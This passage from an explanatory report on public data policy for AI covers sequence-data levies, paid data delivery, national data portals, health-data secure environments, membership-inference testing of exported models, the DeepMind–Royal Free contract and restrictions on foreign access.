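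At a United Nations biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, governments agreed to keep the archives open and collect contributions from the industries that benefit. These include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and services related to sequence data, including AI. Public databases, universities and public research institutions are not expected to pay. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

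The suggested contribution is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. It applies to companies whose three-year averages exceed at least two of these thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The table shows what three hypothetical companies would pay.

| Company | Annual revenue | Annual profit | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | $10 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
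| Seed company | $1 billion | $50 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| AI drug-design company | $200 million | None; it makes a loss | $200,000 | Nothing |

The two rates produce the same contribution when profit is 10% of revenue. If companies can choose, a very profitable one will prefer to pay on revenue and a barely profitable one on profit. Under the profit rate, an AI company that spends more than it earns could contribute nothing for years while investors value it at billions of dollars. The revenue rate would avoid this, though a company still developing its first drug may also have little revenue.

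The suggested contribution applies no matter where a company downloads the sequences. The arrangement is weak because governments agreed only that companies "should" pay. No international body can make them pay unless individual countries pass laws, and the United States, home to many of the largest drug and AI companies, has not joined the underlying treaty.

The fund opened in February 2025, and press reports suggested it might raise up to $1 billion a year. Its first reported contribution, later that year, was $1,000 from the start-up TierraViva AI. A company that pays while its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage, so many may be waiting to see whether governments make the contribution compulsory. The early result is therefore better evidence about voluntary payment than about the contribution rates.

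### Paying for faster delivery

In 2021 Wikimedia launched Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for delivering its data. Anyone can still read Wikipedia, use its ordinary APIs and download complete copies for free. Paying customers get a faster feed of changes in a consistent format, a guarantee that the service will keep working, and technical support. The articles have the same open licence either way.

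A company might pay because the free copies of Wikipedia are less convenient. They appear at intervals, so a chatbot that relied on them could miss an election result or a correction made that morning, and engineers have to extract usable text from complicated page code. The paid service also moves some heavy users off the servers that readers depend on. Google was among the first customers in 2022, and in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too.

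Wikimedia Enterprise earned about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, slightly more than the roughly $3.1 million the Wikimedia Foundation spent on internet hosting. But hosting is a small part of the cost of running Wikipedia, since most of the money goes on staff. Enterprise supplied less than 2% of the Foundation's total revenue of about $185 million, and donors supplied most of the rest. The newer customers have probably increased Enterprise's income since then, though the free copies limit how much the Foundation can charge.

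Public bodies can make data free to use and charge for delivering it. In October 2025 the European weather centre ECMWF put its full catalogue of real-time forecasts under CC BY. It no longer charges for the information, but companies that want large volumes delivered quickly pay for the service. A forecast loses much of its value within hours, so a free copy that arrives late is a poor substitute. The same approach would earn much less from an archive of old newspapers, which a company needs to download only once.

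An AI company that wants Britain's new unemployment rate as soon as the statistics office publishes it might pay for a reliable connection, but one that wants the past 50 years of figures for training would not. Such fees could help pay for the office's servers, but the household survey behind the figures would still depend on public money.

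## How are governments changing the terms of access?

In June 2026 the Governance Lab (GovLab), a research group at New York University, published *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026), a study of how AI is changing data policy. It draws on two discussion sessions with nineteen senior specialists, including the OECD's chief statistician, Taiwan's first digital minister and Brazil's head of open data policy. The first of its seven findings is that "open data" has become too broad a category. People use the term for official statistics, laws, maps, scientific datasets and even scraped web pages, which carry different risks and need different rules.

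Part of the problem is loose use of the term, since scraped pages are not open data by the definition used here. But the finding also applies to strictly open data. For example, a weather record and a register of company directors can carry the same licence, even though only the register names people.

The study is better evidence of what senior officials worry about than of what governments are doing. The organisers chose the participants and attached no probabilities to the findings. They kept themes that came up in both sessions, but the participants had just debated the subject together, so their views were not independent. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic took part. The study recommends that organisations appoint "data stewards", which Verhulst has advocated for years.

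Governments are still releasing data for AI through national programmes, and they are adding conditions mainly to data about people and data with strategic value. This only partly supports participants' claim that open-data policies in many places are still official but no longer have political support.

### Four forms of access

| Form | Who may enter | What may leave | May a trained model leave? | Who can audit the use? |
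|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Anyone | Everything | Yes | Nobody, in practice |
| Registered | Anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms | Usually everything | Usually | The publisher, but only up to the download |
| Secure environment | Approved people with an approved purpose | Results that pass a check | Sometimes, after a check | The operator, and outside auditors if the law requires them |
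| Negotiated contract | The partner that the public body chooses | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract names, plus any regulator with authority |

Trained models need their own column because exporting a model can export information from data that must stay where it is. One programme can also use several of these forms for different datasets.

### Britain's National Data Library

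The Labour Party promised a National Data Library before the 2024 election but had not decided what it would be. In June 2026 the government launched it by renaming data.gov.uk, the portal whose figures the Open Data Institute had tried to extract from language models. *National Data Library* (2026), a government progress update from January, puts the funding at over £100 million.

The library mostly offers fully open data. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many datasets it had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they waited for access. In UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), the minister replied that the portal lists over 46,000 datasets, that companies may use it like anyone else, and that most datasets need no approval, though a few require a licence from the publisher. The minister gave no waiting time for those few because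 the government does not track the exchanges between organisations.

The library lists data that other public bodies publish, so most of its 46,000 datasets are probably not new releases. So far, it has mainly made existing data easier to find. According to *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), the team has removed more than 60,000 broken links and is rebuilding the search. In the long term, it aims to help people find data "beyond open data", but forcing departments to publish is outside the project's scope.

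In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, the journalist James O'Malley interviews the digital minister, Ian Murray, at the launch. Murray says that as much of the data as possible should be open, but that the government could sell some of it. Asked for a rule that separates the two, he says there is none yet. O'Malley considers the library's lack of power over other departments perhaps the biggest missed opportunity. This seems right, because a department that would rather sell a dataset, or simply not maintain it, loses nothing by ignoring the library.

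One of the programme's five pilot projects explores how to prepare the National Archives' legal data for AI systems, so that small businesses can get cheap legal guidance. This project could matter more to AI companies than the portal, because anyone who wants to analyse court judgments in bulk currently needs separate permission from the National Archives.

### India's AIKosh

India launched AIKosh, a national platform for datasets and models, in March 2025. Ministries, companies and research institutions contribute to it, and it held more than 5,000 datasets by the end of that year. Users register, and contributors can require them to get permission for particular datasets. The platform also scores each dataset's readiness for AI, on much the same principle as the British guidelines on AI-ready data.

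Registration gives a publisher a list of people to warn when a figure turns out to be wrong, which anonymous downloads cannot provide. It can also show whether start-ups or only large companies use the data. But the publisher cannot see what happens after the download, and if the licence is open, people can still get a copy elsewhere without registering.

The Indian programme is unusual in pairing data with computing power, a direct response to the paradox of open. The government mission that runs AIKosh also rents out tens of thousands of AI chips at a subsidised rate, which in 2025 was about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

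### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space sets up the largest planned system of secure environments. Suppose a company wants to train a model that detects heart disease from scans. Under the regulation, the process would work as follows:

1. The company applies to a public "health data access body", stating its purpose. Training an AI system for medical research or a medical product is a permitted purpose. Advertising and setting insurance premiums are prohibited.
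2. If the body approves, it issues a permit that names the people who may see the data. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the body can extend it once.
3. Hospitals and other holders must supply the data. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, though a country may override the opt-out for certain public purposes.
4. The company's staff work inside the secure environment, which logs what they do.
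5. The body reviews each download to ensure that only non-personal data leaves.
6. The environment deletes the data within six months of the permit's expiry.

The environments must undergo regular audits, including some by third parties. The UK Biobank leak suggests that reviewing downloads is at least as important.

None of this is available to companies yet. The rules on reusing health data apply to most records from March 2029 and to genetic and clinical trial data from March 2031. Countries must name their access bodies by March 2027. In September 2026 the Commission was collecting comments on draft technical rules for the network that will connect these bodies, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian site that tracks European law. Participants at a workshop held by TEHDAS (2026), a European project preparing for the system, said that the secure environments needed strengthening and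 that applications covering several countries still needed pilots.

Britain is building a single point of access to health data, the Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust. The January update planned for the service to begin work by December 2026 and be fully running in December 2030.

### Can a trained model leave a secure environment?

Under the European regulation, only non-personal data may leave a secure environment, so a model may leave only if it counts as non-personal. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on anonymisation that cover AI models. They call for testing whether anyone could be re-identified but do not explain how to design such a test. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for secure environments.

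In the most common test, membership inference, the tester gives the model a patient's record and guesses from its response whether that record was in the training data. If the guesses are much better than chance, the model has retained something about individual patients.

A model can pass this test and still expose someone. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, it would flag about one even if the model leaked nothing. Now suppose that the model really does expose two patients, and that the test catches both. The expected number of flags is:

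2 + (998 × 0.001) ≈ 3

A model that leaks nothing would still produce three or more flags about 8% of the time, so the tester could not be confident that anything was wrong. Yet the draft guidelines require the risk to be insignificant for every individual, including those two. Patients with unusual records are often the most exposed, and an average over all patients hides their risk.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model. The limit holds against every attack, including future ones. However, the noise makes the model less accurate, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has specified how much noise is enough.

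The risk also depends on how outsiders get access to the model. A company that takes the parameters can copy them and attack them indefinitely, and nobody can recall them. If the operator keeps the model and lets outsiders send it questions, the operator can limit the questions or close the service when a better attack appears, although recipients keep the answers they already have.

In practice, the requirements are less demanding. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, asks applicants to complete a questionnaire about how they built their model and plan to use it. One of its many questions is about attack testing. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) reports that secure environments in Britain lack the tools and expertise to check models. It also points out that a ban on exporting models prevents other researchers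 from reproducing the results. The proposed biosecurity data levels would allow this loss of reproducibility for the most hazardous data.

Another difficulty is that nobody can repeat the test with a stronger attack once the operator has deleted the training data. The European regulation partly addresses this by letting the access body store the formula for recreating a dataset if the company asks. An auditor could then rebuild the data later if the hospitals still held the records. Requiring this storage for every exported model would be an easy improvement.

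### How the NHS contract with DeepMind failed

Contracts are the most flexible form of access, and the outcome depends heavily on who writes them. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known failure. Experts wrote the report for the Global Partnership on AI, and the OECD hosts it but does not endorse it.

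In 2015 the Royal Free London hospital trust, part of the NHS, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, which was building Streams, an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. The trust transferred identifiable records of 1.6 million patients from three hospitals, covering five years. Many of these people had no kidney injury, and some were no longer patients. When DeepMind announced the project in early 2016, it did not mention how much data it had. The public learned that from an investigation by *New Scientist*.

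The two organisations argued that the app was for patients' direct care, so patients had given implied consent, as they do when one doctor passes notes to another. The Information Commissioner rejected this argument because the trust had used the records to test the app, and testing is not care. The trust had also neither told patients nor let them opt out. The Commissioner found that the arrangement broke data protection law but imposed no fine.

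The Commissioner, the medicines regulator and the Health Research Authority could have reviewed the deal beforehand, but nobody asked them for approval. The trust relied on a self-assessment of technical security, which could show that the transfer was encrypted but not that it was justified. Adams and colleagues also report that the contract did not stop DeepMind from using the data for other purposes.

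The failure in the Streams case was in the contract, because a private negotiation decided who got the data and how much, and only journalists audited the deal effectively. It was not a case of a model memorising patients, since Streams used an existing NHS formula instead of a model trained on the records.

DeepMind's later work with Moorfields Eye Hospital went much better, which Adams and colleagues attribute to closer attention to consent and medical ethics. So the same kind of contract with the same company could work. But a patient could not have told the good agreement from the bad one in advance, and this is a strong argument for publishing such contracts before any data is shared.

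### The Genesis Mission and other American plans

President Trump's executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with scientific datasets and train AI models on the data. The datasets include open, restricted federal and private data. The order set a target of August 2026 for demonstrating a first working version of the system on at least one scientific problem.

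The mission controls access through secure environments and contracts. The order requires the department to set strict security rules for outside partners and to specify in its agreements who will own and license the resulting inventions and models. It also requires annual progress reports to the President, though these are not independent audits. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. Signing an agreement does not by itself give a company access to restricted data. However, Adams and colleagues warn that such partnerships can give the chosen companies an unfair advantage, which is a reasonable concern for start-ups outside the group.

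Other American plans would widen access. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed secure computing environments at the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, where approved users could work with restricted federal data. It also proposed a public website to help people find such data. If the government builds the environments and publishes the criteria for admission, they would be fairer to small developers than separate agreements.

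### Limits on foreign access

Some new conditions depend on where the user is. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", which at the time were China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies above certain quantities:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genome data | 100 people |
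| Fingerprints, faceprints and other biometric data | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |

The rule covers even anonymised or encrypted data, so an American company cannot sell 5,000 anonymised genomes to a Chinese AI developer. However, it exempts information lawfully available from public government records, so the same developer could still obtain a state's voter list. This exemption is consistent with open data, but it means the rule does not protect people's data that was already public.

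That month, the National Institutes of Health closed its controlled-access archives to institutions in the same six countries. The closure did not affect open archives such as the Protein Data Bank.

The European health regulation requires reciprocity. An applicant based outside the EU will be eligible only if its country joins the network or gives Europeans access to health data on terms no stricter than the EU's own. A large American company could presumably apply through an Irish subsidiary, but an American start-up without an EU subsidiary would have to wait for the United States to qualify.

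The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, concludes that moving European data abroad for pooled global datasets "is now a legal liability". This is somewhat overstated. The regulation still allows transfers of personal health data that comply with the GDPR, though countries may add conditions, and anonymous results can usually leave. But a company that wants to copy records from ten countries onto one server will find it much easier to send its software to the data instead.

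Poorer countries have a different concern, that foreign companies will take their data and sell the resulting products back to them. Adams and colleagues cite a 2018 deal for the Chinese company CloudWalk to build an identification system for Zimbabwe. By their account, CloudWalk obtained a national database of faces that it could use to improve its own products. Zimbabwe had no data protection law at the time. Zable and Verhulst's participants cautioned that restricting access is not enough in such cases, because a country also needs the skills and computing power to use its own data.

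Restrictions on who may receive a dataset can also fail because they don't stop others from inferring its contents. The Taiwanese government kept its traffic-light timings on a protected network, but a navigation app still displayed accurate countdowns, which the company had worked out from where its users' cars stopped and started.

### Do conditions protect people or large companies?

Supporters of graded access argue that governments will not openly publish sensitive data such as hospital records, so secure environments allow research that would otherwise be impossible. Access conditions also let a government tell people who can use which data and for what purposes, which it cannot do with open data. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), based on ten focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025, found that participants strongly wanted this information.

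Many open-data advocates reply that conditions entrench large companies. Every application involves lawyers, paperwork and waiting, whatever the applicant's size. If applying for a dataset costs €40,000, a start-up with €1 million spends 4% of its money before training anything, while the same expense is negligible for Google. Officials with discretion add to the disadvantage because they find it safer to approve a famous company than an unknown one. Evidence that free Landsat images helped small mining companies most suggests that the public could lose similar benefits if governments required applications for comparable data.

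The case for unconditional access is stronger for weather records, official statistics and most maps, where a condition would protect nobody, while the case for graded access is stronger for health records and genomes. The main disagreement is over material in between, such as court judgments, which are public for good reasons but full of personal details. Anyone who wants a condition on such material should have to name the harm it would prevent, because conditions are easy to add and the people they exclude rarely complain.

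How much a secure environment favours large companies also depends on its design. If fees are high and applicants wait a year for a decision, it will suit only large companies. But an environment that supplies computing power, as Genomics England's research environment does, could help a small developer more than a free download would. Governments could measure this by publishing waiting times and approval rates by company size.

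| Test | Fully open | Registered | Secure environment | Negotiated contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Unsuitable for sensitive personal data | Little better, though the publisher knows who took a copy | Good if someone checks every output | Depends on the terms; poor at the Royal Free |
| Preventing misuse | None after release | Deters only people who give their real names | Strong for the data, uncertain for models | Depends on monitoring and penalties |
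| Cost to the publisher | Low, apart from crawler traffic | Slightly higher | High, for staff, computing and checks | High for each deal, though the partner may pay |
| Small developers | Best | Nearly as good | Harder, unless fees are low and computing is included | Worst |
| Reproducible research | Best, if old versions stay available | Good | Possible for other approved users | Poor, unless the contract provides for it |

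A public body can set different terms of access for different data. Britain's statistics office publishes its unemployment table openly and lets accredited researchers study the individual survey answers in a secure environment. A chatbot developer needs only the table, while a researcher studying why people leave work needs the individual answers. Requiring an application for both would burden the developer without giving respondents any more protection.
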